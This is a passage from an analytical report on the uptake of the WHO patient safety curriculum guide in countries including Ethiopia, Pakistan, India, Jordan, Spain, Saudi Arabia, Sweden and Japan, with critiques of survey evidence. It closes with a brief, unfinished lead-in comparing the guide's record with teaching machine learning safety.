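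Reports of uptake also vary in strength as evidence. Praise from staff at one school shows interest in teaching the guide there, but not at other schools. A published trial is better evidence because teachers taught specific topics and the results were measured. A change in national requirements can reach schools that have shown no interest in the guide, but follow-up is needed to establish whether they teach the material. Most of the evidence from low- and middle-income countries comes from single schools.

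### Ethiopia after the first trial

Gondar and Mekelle, the two Ethiopian schools in the first trial, both said they would keep and develop the teaching. Gondar later joined the field test, so its interest lasted until at least 2012.

Later evidence from Gondar is ambiguous. In a survey of final-year students in the winter of 2015–16, about 18% of the medical interns said patient safety was a separate course, 35% said it was a chapter in another course, 24% said it was a small topic within a chapter, and 23% said it was not in their curriculum. These students had presumably all taken much the same degree. Some teaching had probably continued, but in a form that many of them did not recognise as a subject. The survey did not cover WHO's guide. It is unclear whether Mekelle kept its teaching.

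*Patient safety knowledge, attitude and practice among undergraduate health science students* (Mohammed, Woldearegay and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 survey of 678 students at Jimma University, in the south-west, which was not among the schools that completed either trial. All the students had at least three months' experience on placement. Two-thirds had heard of patient safety, but only 16.5% had received any formal training in it, and 83 said they had harmed a patient.

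Of the students with formal training, 28% reported good safety practice, compared with 18% of those without it. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. However, one of these was knowledge of patient safety, and a good course would presumably improve practice by increasing that knowledge. The adjustment may therefore have hidden a real benefit. The survey is too weak to show whether training improves practice, since students judged their own practice and only 112 had been trained.

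Ethiopia has also taken national action, but in hospitals. The business newspaper Addis Fortune reported that the health ministry and WHO had produced the country's first national patient safety guideline. It advises health workers on preventing errors but does not set a university curriculum. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit that helped with the guideline, has trained more than 3,700 health workers, which may help the students they teach on placement.

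### What officials reported in 2016

Ginsburg, Dhingra-Kumar and Donaldson (2017) contacted officials in health ministries and WHO country offices in four of WHO's six regions for *What stage are low-income and middle-income countries (LMICs) at with patient safety*, the broadest survey of poorer countries. They could not include the African region, which has the highest proportion of low-income countries, because the region's leadership was changing. Neelam Dhingra-Kumar worked for WHO, and Liam Donaldson had chaired the programme that produced the guide.

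In January 2016, 44 officials from 27 countries replied to questions about patient safety curricula. Seventeen said their country was considering a curriculum, 13 that it was planning one, five that teaching was under way, and four that it was fully established. The other five knew of no such plans. The article presents these figures as numbers of countries, but they count officials, so some countries are counted more than once.

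Nine reports of actual teaching is a low figure seven years after WHO released the first guide, and it probably overstates uptake. When the researchers asked officials why they had not replied, most of those who answered said they knew of no work on a patient safety curriculum.

In April the team surveyed people with closer knowledge of health education, most of them in universities or ministries, and 31 replied. Of the 21 who described the curriculum their organisation was introducing, 15 named a WHO guide (nine) or an adaptation of one (six). Schools were selective about which topics they taught. Among 17 respondents, 12 said that schools had taught the introductory topic and ten medication safety, compared with seven each for human factors and systems. Only three mentioned teamwork, which WHO considered essential preparation for the clinical topics. Comments from about half the respondents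 suggested that schools mostly taught the material in short modules, single lectures or part of an existing course.

### Pakistan: ten interviews at one university

Ginsburg's team counted the countries that were hesitating but had little space to explore why. Misbah and Mahboob (2017), in *Strengths, weaknesses, opportunities, and threats analysis of integrating the World Health Organization patient safety curriculum*, looked more closely at one institution, Riphah International University in Islamabad. In March and April 2017, Samreen Misbah interviewed nine senior teachers, from subjects including surgery, pharmacology and pathology, and the director of the university's new institute for health care improvement and safety, for about 50 minutes each.

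The researchers sorted the answers into strengths and weaknesses, which the university could control, and opportunities and threats, which came from outside.

| Category | What staff raised (number of the ten who did so) |
|---|---|
| Strengths | The need for a formal curriculum (9); preventing harm as a reason to teach it (10); starting early in the degree (8) |
| Weaknesses | Low awareness among teachers (10); teaching that was only informal (9); the need for staff training (10) |
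| Opportunities | National work on a new curriculum (9); mistakes as a chance to learn (10); the WHO guide (10) |
| Threats | Attitudes to safety in Pakistani culture (10); resistance at several levels (10); the part played by regulators (7) |

Some of the sorting is odd. The need for a curriculum is a gap, and it counts as a strength only in that staff agreed about it. The individual comments are more useful. A pharmacologist was already teaching students informally how to prevent infections because she had no curriculum to follow. A physiologist thought checks would threaten people "who are not doing things right".

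Staff found the guide flexible and easy to use, as long as each school adapted it. They preferred to introduce it in modules and test it at one institution first, because they expected the whole guide to strain a school's resources. Misbah and Mahboob concluded that the guide could succeed if the Pakistan Medical and Dental Council, which regulated medical degrees, made it compulsory. They acknowledged that they had not interviewed anyone from the Council.

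This evidence comes from one enthusiastic school. The researchers chose teachers with a background in medical education, who were likely to favour a new curriculum, and the tenth interviewee ran a safety institute. Nobody had yet taught the guide to students as part of the study. The interviews give a good account of the problems sympathetic staff expected, but sceptical staff might have raised different objections.

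A later national study suggests wider support in Pakistan. The study, cited by Ayub, Afzal and colleagues (2024) in *Exploring medical and nursing students' perceptions about a patient safety course*, found that the leaders of 88 medical schools ranked patient safety teaching among their top three reforms to the national curriculum, though their ranking does not make it a requirement.

### India: changing the national rules

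India has gone further than most poorer countries in trying to change what every school teaches. Two of its medical institutions had already taken part in WHO's trials when the Government of India introduced its *National Patient Safety Implementation Framework (2018-2025)*, which was meant for the whole health system. One of the framework's objectives was to include patient safety in medical and nursing education and continue it through training at work. Under the competency-based medical curriculum of 2018, new graduates are also expected to know about patient safety.

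When the framework was still a draft, the news site Medical Dialogues reported a stronger proposal. The government wanted professional councils to tie licensing and recertification to a set number of credit hours in patient safety. This would give doctors and colleges an incentive to take the subject seriously that WHO could not provide. The draft does not show whether the councils adopted the proposal.

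The drug-development magazine DIA Global Forum later reported that India was revising its medical, nursing and pharmacy syllabuses to include learning objectives based on the WHO guide. A revision on that scale could in principle do more than dozens of pilot projects, but its effect would depend heavily on whether colleges have to teach the objectives and examine students on them.

Progress seems to have been slow. A 2025 white paper from CAHO, an association of accredited Indian health care organisations, described limited progress towards the framework's goals and fragmented safety work across institutions. CAHO was campaigning for more safety teaching, so it had reason to emphasise the shortcomings. Even so, its account gives reason not to treat a national framework as proof of what happens in classrooms.

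### Jordan: a trial with nursing students

*The patient safety curriculum* (Al-Nawafleh, Musleh and Nawafleh, 2024) describes how a Jordanian team taught nursing students from the guide at a public university in autumn 2019 and measured the result. With limited money and staff, they taught only two of the eleven topics, the introduction to patient safety and infection control. They kept WHO's lectures but used recent Jordanian incidents as cases.

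The team invited 373 students to complete a questionnaire before the teaching and again three months later. It received 253 replies the first time and 218 the second. Before the course, 172 students said their university had taught patient safety, but only 40 had taken a course in it.

Students' ratings of their own knowledge rose on all seven questions, each scored out of five. Knowledge of the role of health care organisations in error reporting rose most, from 1.90 to 2.87. Knowing how to report an error rose from 2.34 to 2.92, and knowing how to speak up about one rose from 2.67 to 3.18. Confidence in challenging a colleague who was careless about safety did not improve, going from 3.48 to 3.42.

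The article's claims about statistical significance are unreliable because the p-values in its tables match the correlations between students' first and second answers, not the changes in the averages. For example, the article reports a 0.35-point rise in self-rated knowledge of the types of error as not significant, but gives a p-value of 0.000 for a 0.06-point fall in agreement that Jordan has a safe health system. Recalculating from the published averages, assuming 218 matched pairs, shows that the rise is significant and the fall is not.

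The same calculation supports all seven gains in self-rated knowledge, but not the article's claim that students became significantly better at talking about their own errors. It also shows that students rated learning to deal with their errors as significantly less important afterwards, with the score falling from 4.49 to 4.23. The article presents this as a gain. The fall may mean little because the starting scores were so high.

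The correlations between students' first and second answers to the questionnaire ranged from 0.03 to 0.26, so the first answer barely predicted the second. The questions may have been too vague to produce stable answers, or the team may have matched the forms incorrectly.

Al-Nawafleh and colleagues acknowledged that they had no control group and that students might have learned about safety on placement. They also described a knowledge test in their methods but reported no scores. Those scores would have been the most useful result, since the field test had already cast doubt on self-ratings. The Jordanian trial shows that a school with little money can adapt and teach two topics, but it is poor evidence of how much the students learned.

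### What students in Karachi took from a safety course

Ayub and colleagues studied a longer course at Aga Khan University in Karachi, one of Pakistan's largest academic medical centres. Teachers there based the course on one at Johns Hopkins University in the United States rather than on WHO's guide, but the study still helps show how students in a middle-income country respond to similar material.

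Between March 2021 and April 2022, the university gave the same four-and-a-half-day course to separate groups of medical and nursing students. It covered human factors, teamwork, infection control and how to tell a patient about an error. At the end, 577 of the 641 students (184 in medicine and 393 in nursing) wrote about what they had learned.

Many students had not known how often errors happen or how serious they can be. One medical student described an aunt who went into hospital with an eye infection and received a drug meant for the next patient. The aunt became seriously ill, and for a long time the doctor did not tell the family why. The student now understood that earlier disclosure might have limited the harm.

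Medical and nursing students drew different lessons from the course. About 28% of medical students wrote about systems or avoiding blame, compared with 8% of nursing students. Nursing students more often wrote that they needed to be careful and vigilant (22% versus 9%). Ayub and colleagues suggested that nurses might be more exposed to blame in hospitals run mainly by senior doctors, or that nursing degrees concentrate more on practical skills.

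If nurses are more likely to take the blame, it makes sense for them to learn vigilance from the course, even though that was not its main intended lesson. Teaching the professions together might help, as WHO hoped in 2011, but only if nursing students feel able to disagree with medical students.

These percentages are based on what students chose to mention, so a nursing student who didn't write about systems may still have understood them. Students also knew the reflections were part of the course assessment, although they received credit just for completing them. One of the two researchers who analysed the answers had helped run the course. Like the Islamabad interviews, this evidence comes from one committed university, although here the students had taken a course.

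### Sri Lanka: are the teachers willing?

In *A critical realist analysis of nursing educators' willingness to learn and teach*, Dissanayake, Warnakulasuriya and Gobin (2025) published a plan for a study of nursing educators in Sri Lanka, with no results yet. They noted that WHO's regional strategy for 2016 to 2025 had proposed including patient safety in all professional health courses. In the strategy's final year, they thought very little was still known about what Sri Lankan schools taught on the subject.

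The team plans to begin by checking nursing curricula for five ideas, including human factors, adverse event reporting and root cause analysis. It will record whether the curriculum mentions each idea explicitly, partially or not at all. This is useful because a survey of teachers alone might show that they liked a subject missing from their courses.

The educators will then answer two questionnaires. One measures their general willingness to change. The other sorts their concerns about a new subject into seven stages, from indifference, through worries about how it will affect them and how much preparation it needs, to ideas for improving it. The educators will explain the reasons for their answers in interviews.

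The stages matter because they call for different kinds of help. A workshop might satisfy a lecturer who has never heard of root cause analysis and needs information, but it might irritate one who already understands it and needs time because they spend every evening preparing classes.

### How the obstacles work

Respondents to Ginsburg and colleagues' second survey chose from a list of 23 possible barriers. Several of the most common choices related to staff and institutions, and few respondents objected to the curriculum itself.

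| Barrier | Respondents who chose it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Too little training for teachers | 14 |
| Lack of government commitment | 9 |
| Lack of commitment from the organisation | 9 |
| Poor fit with the wider system, such as how teachers are paid | 8 |
| Poor fit with the way schools assess students | 7 |
| No space in the curriculum | 5 |
| Belief among leaders that outsiders had imposed the curriculum | 5 |
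| Belief among leaders that the curriculum was not needed | 4 |

#### Few trained teachers

A shortage of trained teachers limits which topics students learn. The field test schools left out quality improvement for this reason. The pharmacologist in Islamabad pointed out that the people who train the teachers would need training too.

Of Sri Lanka's 413 permanent nursing educators, 297 work in 16 training schools attached to hospitals. Training a few university lecturers would therefore not reach the teachers of most nursing students.

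#### Crowded timetables

Only five of Ginsburg's 21 respondents chose lack of space in the curriculum as a barrier, which is surprising given how much of WHO's advice was about finding it. One possible reason is that many of their organisations were still planning and had not yet had to take time from other courses. Respondents may also have considered staffing more urgent, since they could not use the time without someone to teach the subject.

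The way universities pay lecturers can make a crowded timetable a greater obstacle to adopting the guide. If a university pays lecturers for teaching classes but not for preparing new ones, a lecturer who adopts the guide does the extra preparation unpaid. Free materials reduce this work but do not eliminate it.

#### Cases that assume equipment

A case can also fail because it assumes a better-equipped hospital than the students' own. Suppose a class discusses why a surgeon did not change his gloves after answering the phone. Students in a hospital with plenty of gloves will talk about habit and hierarchy. But if the hospital regularly runs out, the surgeon may have been saving a pair for the next patient, and a teacher who follows the original notes will miss the main cause.

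There is less evidence for this obstacle than for the shortage of teachers. Some schools in the field test worried that the guide might not suit places with few resources, and a pathologist in Islamabad told Misbah, "One curriculum does not fit all." In *Why is patient safety so hard in low-income countries?*, Aveling, Kayonga and colleagues (2015) asked staff at two East African hospitals about the obstacles to safe care. Ayub and colleagues cite this work to show that material conditions, staffing and relations between professions are important. Students in such hospitals need to learn how to work as safely as possible with what they have, and how to argue for what they lack.

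#### Wards where errors are punished

The most difficult obstacle is how wards respond to reported errors. The guide teaches students to report errors, but a student who does so and sees a nurse punished as a result will probably keep quiet next time. Classmates will notice, and even those who have never filed a report can be discouraged from doing so.

Surveys from several countries suggest that many students work in such conditions. At Jimma, only 21% of students said their supervisors encouraged them to report errors. Al-Nawafleh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 158 final-year nursing students in Jordan, in which a quarter had used an incident report for errors they observed. Dissanayake and colleagues cite research in which 38% of student nurses in Sri Lanka agreed with blaming and punishing people who make errors.

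*Perceptions and attitudes toward patient safety* (2026), a survey of 1,233 students at the University of Aden in Yemen, found that fewer than 24% were familiar with the reporting procedure. The survey used questions adapted from WHO's guide, as Mohammed and colleagues had partly done at Jimma. Researchers can thus use the guide to measure a gap in students' knowledge even where no teacher has used it to fill that gap.

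Telling a family about a mistake may also put health workers in physical danger. Misbah and Mahboob cite a Pakistani study that listed human error and poor communication among the reasons for violence against health workers. A lesson on disclosing mistakes should therefore cover who ought to be in the room and how the hospital will protect its staff, because students could otherwise reasonably decide that it is safer to say nothing.

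### What helped

Using local cases is the easiest improvement to make. The Jordanian team replaced WHO's examples with incidents that its own staff could analyse in detail, and it needed no new equipment. Foreign cases can still be useful, which is a good reason for a school to keep one or two of WHO's originals. In Karachi, teachers combined local examples with the death of Josie King, a patient at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Students were shocked that this could happen at a famous American hospital, and some concluded that errors were not just a problem of poor countries.

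The course's timing also helped, because the medical students in Karachi were about to begin their clinical years. About 23% of them wrote that the course had prepared them for those years.

Starting with a few topics also seems sensible for a school with few teachers. Farley and colleagues reported that many schools in the field test had not considered patient safety a priority beforehand, but became more committed as they worked with the guide. Many planned to teach all eleven topics eventually, though schools do not always carry out such plans.

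A leader with enough authority can protect the new teaching while staff learn. In the study by Ginsburg and colleagues, 16 of the 17 respondents who described their planning said such a leader or team had taken charge, but fewer than half said their organisation had provided money or high-quality training. Leadership was not enough to get most of these organisations beyond planning.

Regulators could give a dean in Islamabad or Delhi a reason to pay for training by including patient safety in accreditation standards. Ginsburg and colleagues recommended this, and pointed to the medical councils of Australia and Britain, which require schools to show that students are learning about patient safety. But the standards need to specify what students must be able to do, and schools need time to prepare their teachers. If India required credit hours in patient safety before its colleges had anyone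 to teach human factors, many would probably meet the requirement with lectures on infection control.

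## From voluntary guide to global target, 2019 to 2026

For its first ten years, the guide depended mostly on teachers and deans who chose to use it. In May 2019 the World Health Assembly tried to involve governments by adopting a resolution called "Global action on patient safety". The resolution urged member states to prioritize patient safety in their health policies and asked WHO to write a plan.

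In 2021, the Assembly adopted the resulting plan, WHO's *Global Patient Safety Action Plan 2021–2030*. It has seven objectives, with five strategies under each. For every strategy, WHO suggests actions for governments, for hospitals and clinics, for other bodies such as universities and professional associations, and for itself. The fifth objective covers health workers' education, skills and safety. Under it, WHO recommends that countries adopt the curriculum guide nationally and include patient safety in degree courses and in training at work.

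WHO still could not set any university's syllabus, but it could now ask governments to report their progress. The plan has ten core indicators with global targets, and WHO agreed to report progress to the Assembly in 2023 and every two years until 2031. The education indicator is the proportion of countries that have included a patient safety curriculum in education programmes or courses for health professionals. Any patient safety curriculum counts, so a country can meet the indicator without using WHO's guide.

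### What governments reported

WHO opened its first survey of member states in October 2022, and 108 of the 194 completed it. Each government appointed an officer to answer the questions, so the results are self-assessments. WHO published them in its *Global patient safety report 2024* (2024).

| What governments reported | Share of the 108 countries |
|---|---|
| National adoption or adaptation of the guide | 17% |
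| Adoption in progress | 45% |
| Patient safety in undergraduate courses for all health professions | 20% |
| Patient safety in at least one undergraduate course, but not all | 53% |
| Patient safety in all relevant postgraduate courses | 23% |
| A working national institution that teaches patient safety | 22% |
| Patient safety competencies in licensing and relicensing rules | 14% |
| Enough patient safety trainers | 10% or 14% |

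The 17% amounts to 18 countries, more than a decade after the multi-professional edition appeared. The proportion across all WHO member states is probably lower, because governments with little to report had less reason to complete a long questionnaire. If none of the 86 countries that did not respond had adopted the guide, the figure would be 9%.

The "in progress" category is broad and could include both a ministry that has nearly finished a translation and one that has held a single meeting.

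The report's summary puts the share of countries with enough trainers at 14%, but its chapter on education puts it at 10%. The chapter also gives 14% as the share of countries with working training centres below national level, so the summary may repeat that figure by mistake. Either way, no more than about 15 governments thought they had enough people to teach patient safety.

For the education indicator, WHO used a figure of 20%, the share of countries that included patient safety in the undergraduate courses of every health profession. The indicator's wording would also have allowed WHO to count countries with even one such course, which would have raised the figure to 73%. WHO deserves some credit for choosing the lower figure. Nursing courses were the most likely to cover patient safety, and did so in 67% of countries.

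#### Differences between regions and income groups

WHO also turned the answers into scores out of ten, describing those below 4 as basic, 4 to 7 as progressing and above 7 as advanced.

| WHO region | Patient safety in education and training | Patient safety competencies as regulatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Americas | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 4.6 | 2.9 |
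| Europe | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| South-East Asia | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Western Pacific | 6.1 | 4.2 |

No region reached the advanced level in either column. Africa, which the 2016 survey of officials had to leave out, had the lowest score for education. In every other region, regulation scored lower than education. This is a serious weakness because the 2016 survey and staff in Islamabad had both looked to regulators to make schools act.

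High-income countries had the highest median scores for education, and most countries that had adopted the guide were high-income or upper-middle-income. But scores varied widely within each income group, and some poorer countries reported doing more than some richer ones. Income made less difference to training at work than to degree courses, perhaps because a hospital can arrange a short course without changing a university's timetable.

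#### What countries meant by adoption

The examples that governments gave WHO vary widely. Mongolia translated the guide and began a six-month training course in 2022. Singapore based its national outcomes for medical graduates on the guide. Since 2017, Malaysia has run a patient safety course, aligned with the guide, for junior health professionals, who have already left university. Switzerland included elements of the guide in the competencies it requires of medical degrees, but what students learn still depends on the institution. Iran had a translation but had not yet added it to its health courses.

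These are all reasonable uses of the guide, but they would affect students very differently. A medical student in Singapore has to meet outcomes based on it, whereas one in Iran may never have heard of it.

### Does adopting the guide lead to more teaching?

Of the countries that had put patient safety into all their undergraduate and postgraduate health courses, 65% had also adopted the guide. WHO took this to suggest that the guide can help countries introduce such teaching.

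If WHO counted only completed adoptions, its published percentages imply that 11 or 13 of the 18 countries that had adopted the Guide had full curricula at both levels, compared with six or seven of the 90 others. Only 20% of the 108 countries had full undergraduate curricula, so at most 22 can have had them at both levels. Of the countries with full curricula at both levels, 65% had adopted the Guide, and in a group that small, the only fractions that round to 65% are 11 out of 17 and 13 out of 20.

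| | Countries | With full curricula at both levels |
|---|---|---|
| Had adopted the guide | 18 | 11 or 13 (61% or 72%) |
| Had not adopted it | 90 | 6 or 7 (7% or 8%) |

The association is much stronger than it appears from the 65% alone, but it does not show that the guide caused the teaching. A government with a well-funded patient safety office is more likely both to adopt a WHO guide and to press universities to teach the subject. Both answers also came from the same questionnaire, and some officials may have treated them as the same achievement, since a ministry that puts the guide's topics into its national curriculum can report both.

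Patient safety teaching may also have come before the guide. Australia told WHO that the guide had influenced its health education and that all its health courses included patient safety. But Australia's own framework predated the guide and supplied most of its content, so Australian universities would probably teach patient safety today even if WHO had never written the guide.

The later surveys offer a better test. About 49 countries said they were still adopting the guide. WHO could check whether those that finish then add patient safety to more courses than countries that did not adopt the guide but had similar incomes and similar teaching in 2022. This comparison would still depend on governments knowing what their universities teach.

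### What Spanish syllabuses contained

For *Evaluating the Integration of Patient Safety in Medical Training in Spain* (2024), Aranaz Andrés, Espinel Ruiz and colleagues searched medical faculties' websites for syllabuses for the 2023–2024 academic year. They found syllabuses for 38 of the country's 49 faculties and checked them for each of the guide's eleven topics.

| Topic | Faculties, out of 38 |
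|---|---|
| 1. What is patient safety? | 31 |
| 9. Infection control | 24 |
| 7. Quality improvement | 13 |
| 5. Learning from errors | 7 |
| 6. Clinical risk | 6 |
| 10. Invasive procedures | 4 |
| 8. Patients and carers | 3 |
| 3. Systems and complexity | 2 |
| 4. Teamwork | 2 |
| 11. Medication safety | 2 |
| 2. Human factors | None |

Thirty-one faculties (82%) included some patient safety content, and seven included none. Coverage was thin, with 21 faculties (55%) including between one and three topics. The most topics any faculty included was seven.

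Spanish faculties taught quality improvement surprisingly often, given that no school in WHO's field test taught it. This is probably because most Spanish medical degrees have a course in preventive medicine, whose teachers already deal with infections and the quality of care. Of the 31 faculties that taught any patient safety, 22 did so mainly in that course. No faculty listed human factors, which has no comparable course.

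The researchers counted a topic only if the course explicitly mentioned patient safety, which probably understated coverage. A pharmacology lecture on prescribing errors that never used the phrase would not count, which may be why medication safety appears at only two faculties. On the other hand, a topic listed in a syllabus may not have been taught. The eleven faculties without accessible syllabuses could have better or worse coverage than the rest.

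Even with these uncertainties, the audit shows how a national requirement can have little effect. In 2008, Spain's official gazette listed patient safety strategies among the competencies medical students must acquire. A Spanish official could therefore have truthfully told WHO that patient safety was part of medical education. Fifteen years later, 28 of the 38 faculties listed three topics or fewer.

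Spain may not be unusual. Aranaz Andrés and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found patient safety teaching in only 36% of European medical faculties, although Europe had the second-highest regional score for education in WHO's survey. The two sources used different methods and covered different sets of countries, so they do not directly contradict each other. But only a faculty knows whether the teaching its ministry requires is actually on the timetable.

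### What the research covers

Published studies give some idea of what happens in the schools that do teach patient safety. For *Patient safety education in undergraduate medical education through a global lens* (2025), Aldardeir, Abdullah and Jones searched five databases for studies of patient safety teaching for medical students published between 2013 and 2023, and selected 28 studies from 720 records.

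Eleven of the reviewed studies came from the Americas (ten of them from the United States), ten from Europe, four from the Eastern Mediterranean, two from the Western Pacific, one from South-East Asia and none from Africa. These counts show where people publish on the subject, and the reviewers read only work available in English. They also left out nursing, pharmacy and classes shared by several professions, so they could not have found most teaching based on the 2011 edition.

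Even within this group, fewer studies drew on WHO's guide (seven) than on the Open School (eleven), a set of online courses from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. A preference for an American product is not surprising, since so many studies in the review were American. The Open School may also be easier to use where few staff know the subject, because students can take a module without a trained lecturer present.

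Most of the teaching was brief, and the shortest activity took half an hour. Two programmes ran through the first two years of a degree, but none lasted the whole degree, although WHO considered integration across a degree ideal. Only one study described how teachers prepared for the course.

Aldardeir and colleagues also classified what each study measured, using Donald Kirkpatrick's four-level scale for evaluating training. The first level is whether students liked the course, the second what they learned, the third whether they behaved differently, and the fourth whether their organisation got better results. Eleven studies reached only the first level, eleven the second, six the third and none the fourth.

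Even six is a generous count, because it includes the study of four Australian medical schools, which surveyed students' attitudes and did not measure what they do on a ward. More than a decade after WHO's first trial, researchers were still mostly asking students for their opinions.

Training for qualified staff has a similar imbalance. *What Do We Know About Contemporary Quality Improvement and Patient Safety Training* (2025), a review by a Greek university and WHO's office in Athens, found 74 courses in studies published between January 2020 and April 2024. The United States accounted for 78% of them. Only 27% taught more than one profession, and just six courses covered human factors engineering, compared with 29 that covered root cause analysis. A lecturer in Kathmandu would find very little evidence in either review about what works in a hospital like theirs.

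### Hands-on support in Saudi Arabia

From 13 to 16 May 2024, WHO ran a mission in Riyadh with the Saudi Patient Safety Centre and the Saudi Commission for Health Specialties to find out how universities taught patient safety and to help them use the guide. WHO (2024) reports that all the health colleges in Saudi universities were represented.

On the first of the four days, participants heard about the guide and teaching in other countries, and the team held a discussion with health educators. On the second day, the team held separate discussions with medicine, dentistry, nursing, pharmacy and other professions, and spoke to students online. On the third, each profession compared its own courses with the guide and suggested where to add new material. On the last, four groups planned how to fill the gaps, win policy-makers' support, build partnerships and teach the professions together.

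Many courses already covered patient safety, but one participant said it came in "bits and pieces". Students said they had understood it as a concept only after graduating. Participants thought infection control, medication safety, invasive procedures and learning from errors were fairly well covered, but every profession needed more on quality improvement. Nursing was ahead of the other professions because it introduced all its students to human factors early in the degree.

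Participants disagreed about when to teach patient safety. Many wanted a separate module in the foundation year, before students specialise. Others thought first-year students knew too little about hospitals to benefit, and preferred to include it in clinical courses and their examinations. The guide has model timetables for both approaches.

One dental college had a promising plan for joint teaching. Students from four health colleges would work through the same simulated case, and an instructor from each college would grade the students from their own college. Dental and pharmacy students could then practise together without one lecturer having to assess both.

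WHO recommended that universities map their existing courses, label the parts that match the guide, identify what is missing and write explicit learning outcomes for it. In 2009, Part A of the guide had set out much the same exercise as the first step for schools. Any of these colleges could have done it alone, but the mission gave deans and lecturers four days to work on it together. Labelling would also address a problem in the Spanish audit, where nobody could tell from a syllabus whether a pharmacology course included medication safety.

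WHO acknowledged that no patients or policy-makers took part in the mission, although several recommendations depended on new policies. The published report has an "X" where the numbers of pharmacy and allied health participants should be. It was written as a plan, so it does not cover whether the colleges later changed their teaching.

The exercise needed only two WHO facilitators, which suggests that WHO could repeat it elsewhere at modest cost. But Saudi Arabia is a high-income country with its own patient safety centre, whose staff helped to run the workshops and could follow them up. A poorer country might have nobody to continue the work after the facilitators left.

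### Countries that wrote their own goals

WHO's 2024 report lists Sweden among its examples of the guide in action and says the country has adapted it. *Development of national competence areas and competence goals for patient safety* (Unbeck, Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) gives a more complicated account. Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare began evaluating the guide in 2021. The evaluation described the guide as valuable inspiration but concluded that Sweden needed more recent safety research and something suited to its own health and education systems. The Board then decided against a formal curriculum and commissioned a set of national goals.

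Five academics and two Board officials drafted the goals between June 2023 and June 2024. They consulted ten subject specialists, revised the draft, and then consulted 13 potential users, including lecturers and senior nurses. The finished framework has 15 competence areas and 113 goals. The consultation changed some wording, which may have made the framework clearer, but removed none of the areas or goals.

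The framework has whole areas on technology, organisational culture, leadership and emergency preparedness. It also calls for health workers to learn from successes as well as failures, which partly addresses the criticism that Sujan and colleagues made of WHO's guide. It does not provide lessons, so a Swedish lecturer can now look up what students should know about medical devices but must still find a case and plan the class.

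Other wealthy countries have also written frameworks. *Integration of patient safety into educational curricula and continuing professional training* (Eloranta, Ketola and Ikonen, 2026) compared four of them with WHO's guide.

| Framework | Year | Main areas |
|---|---|---|
| Australian framework | 2005 | 7 |
| WHO guide | 2011 | 11 |
| Canadian competencies | 2020 | 6 |
| British NHS syllabus | 2022 | 5 |
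| Nordic framework | 2024 | 15 |

All five cover systems thinking, teamwork, risk, human factors and learning from errors. The researchers saw this as a strong basis for common standards. WHO's guide took some of this from the Australian framework, but its similarities to the more recent Canadian, British and Nordic texts suggest that the core of the subject has lasted.

The differences reflect national concerns. The Australian framework gives more space to ethics and bullying, the Canadian one to funding and staffing, and the Nordic one to technology, information security and preparedness. The comparison is less reliable on patient involvement. The Australian framework has a topic on it, but the researchers say only the Nordic framework shares this subject with WHO's guide.

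Eloranta and colleagues judged that the concepts in WHO's guide were sound but that it needed updating, and suggested that a revision could cover digital care and artificial intelligence. Nobody outside the team of three researchers checked this judgment. But Sweden's evaluation had also found that the guide lagged behind current research, and a text from 2011 was almost certainly out of date on hospital technology.

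These frameworks make the 17% harder to interpret, because a country that writes its own goals may teach patient safety better than one that has adopted the guide. However, all four frameworks come from wealthy countries that could pay experts to write them. A ministry without that money still has good reason to start with WHO's free lessons.

### Ready-made lessons in Japan

Japan had a translation and a national core curriculum, but its teachers still lacked classes designed for Japanese students. In 2026 Shimizu, Morishita and colleagues, in *Developing and validating patient safety sessions in Japanese medical education*, published a study of four model sessions that begin to fill this gap:

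- Students discuss everyday failures outside medicine and look for the causes in the surrounding system.
- They watch videos of incidents and practise writing reports.
- Teams carry out a root cause analysis of a simulated clinical case.
- Students practise handling conflict with actors who play patients.

The first session is a good solution to the timing problem that divided the Saudi colleges. First-year students may know nothing about hospitals, but they will have sent a message to the wrong person or left something on a train. The lecturer can use that experience to explain error before clinical teaching begins.

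In October 2024 the researchers sent the plans to 45 patient safety specialists and medical teachers connected with national university hospitals, and 36 replied. The reviewers rated each plan on 14 criteria, including whether its goals were relevant and its resources suitable. All four plans met the required standard in the first round, averaging at least 3.5 out of 4 on every criterion.

This is evidence that experienced reviewers liked the written plans. The study did not test whether students learned from the sessions, because no students took them as part of it. The reviewers also expected practical difficulties, since many lecturers had little experience of leading discussions and hospital safety specialists often had no formal teaching role. Shimizu and colleagues concluded that good content would not be enough without training for teachers and changes in how universities organised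 the work.

Implementation leads in WHO's first trial had said something similar 15 years earlier. Teachers have to practise running a root cause analysis with a room of students, however good the written plan is.

### Is WHO revising the guide?

WHO has given no public sign of a new edition. In mid-2026 its website still offered the 2011 text, with the same eleven topics, and the guide's page did not mention a revision. WHO may have begun one without announcing it, but schools choosing materials now have to base their plans on the existing guide.

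WHO has put more visible effort into courses and networks. In December, WHO's *Newsletter* (2025) reported progress on a Patient Safety Essentials Course for the WHO Academy, its training arm. It also described the last 2025 meeting of the Quality of Care and Patient Safety Education and Training Network, which 49 people attended. Members shared updates and discussed plans for 2026. The network seems more active than the discussion board from WHO's first trial, which nobody used, perhaps because the network holds meetings instead of relying on people to post.

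According to the newsletter, WHO restructured during 2025 and put a single team in charge of quality of care, patient safety and infection control. The merger could help the guide, since infection control is already the topic that schools find easiest to include. It could also leave fewer people with time to revise a long textbook.

The network then arranged a 90-minute webinar with Imperial College London for 3 December 2026 on including quality and patient safety in the education of students who have not yet qualified. According to a notice on the website of Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, the programme would cover the main principles, practical experience, and "feasible actions and resources".

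An online course could reach students whose universities have no patient safety teacher, and WHO could update it more easily than a printed guide. It would not replace everything in the guide, though. Students can learn the difference between a slip and a mistake online, but to practise speaking up in an operating theatre they need colleagues and a teacher to give them feedback.

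## What the guide's record suggests for a shared machine learning safety curriculum

Machine learning safety is the study of how to keep machine learning systems from causing harm through failure, misuse or misaligned goals. Lecturers who want to add it to a computing degree face some of the obstacles that patient safety teachers faced before 2009. In *Cultivating New Guidelines for Inclusive AI Education in Higher Ed*, Halmi (2026) reported that many academics want to teach responsible AI but doubt they have the time or resources to create new courses. Unlike the patient safety teachers, they already have plenty of free teaching material.

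### What teachers can already use

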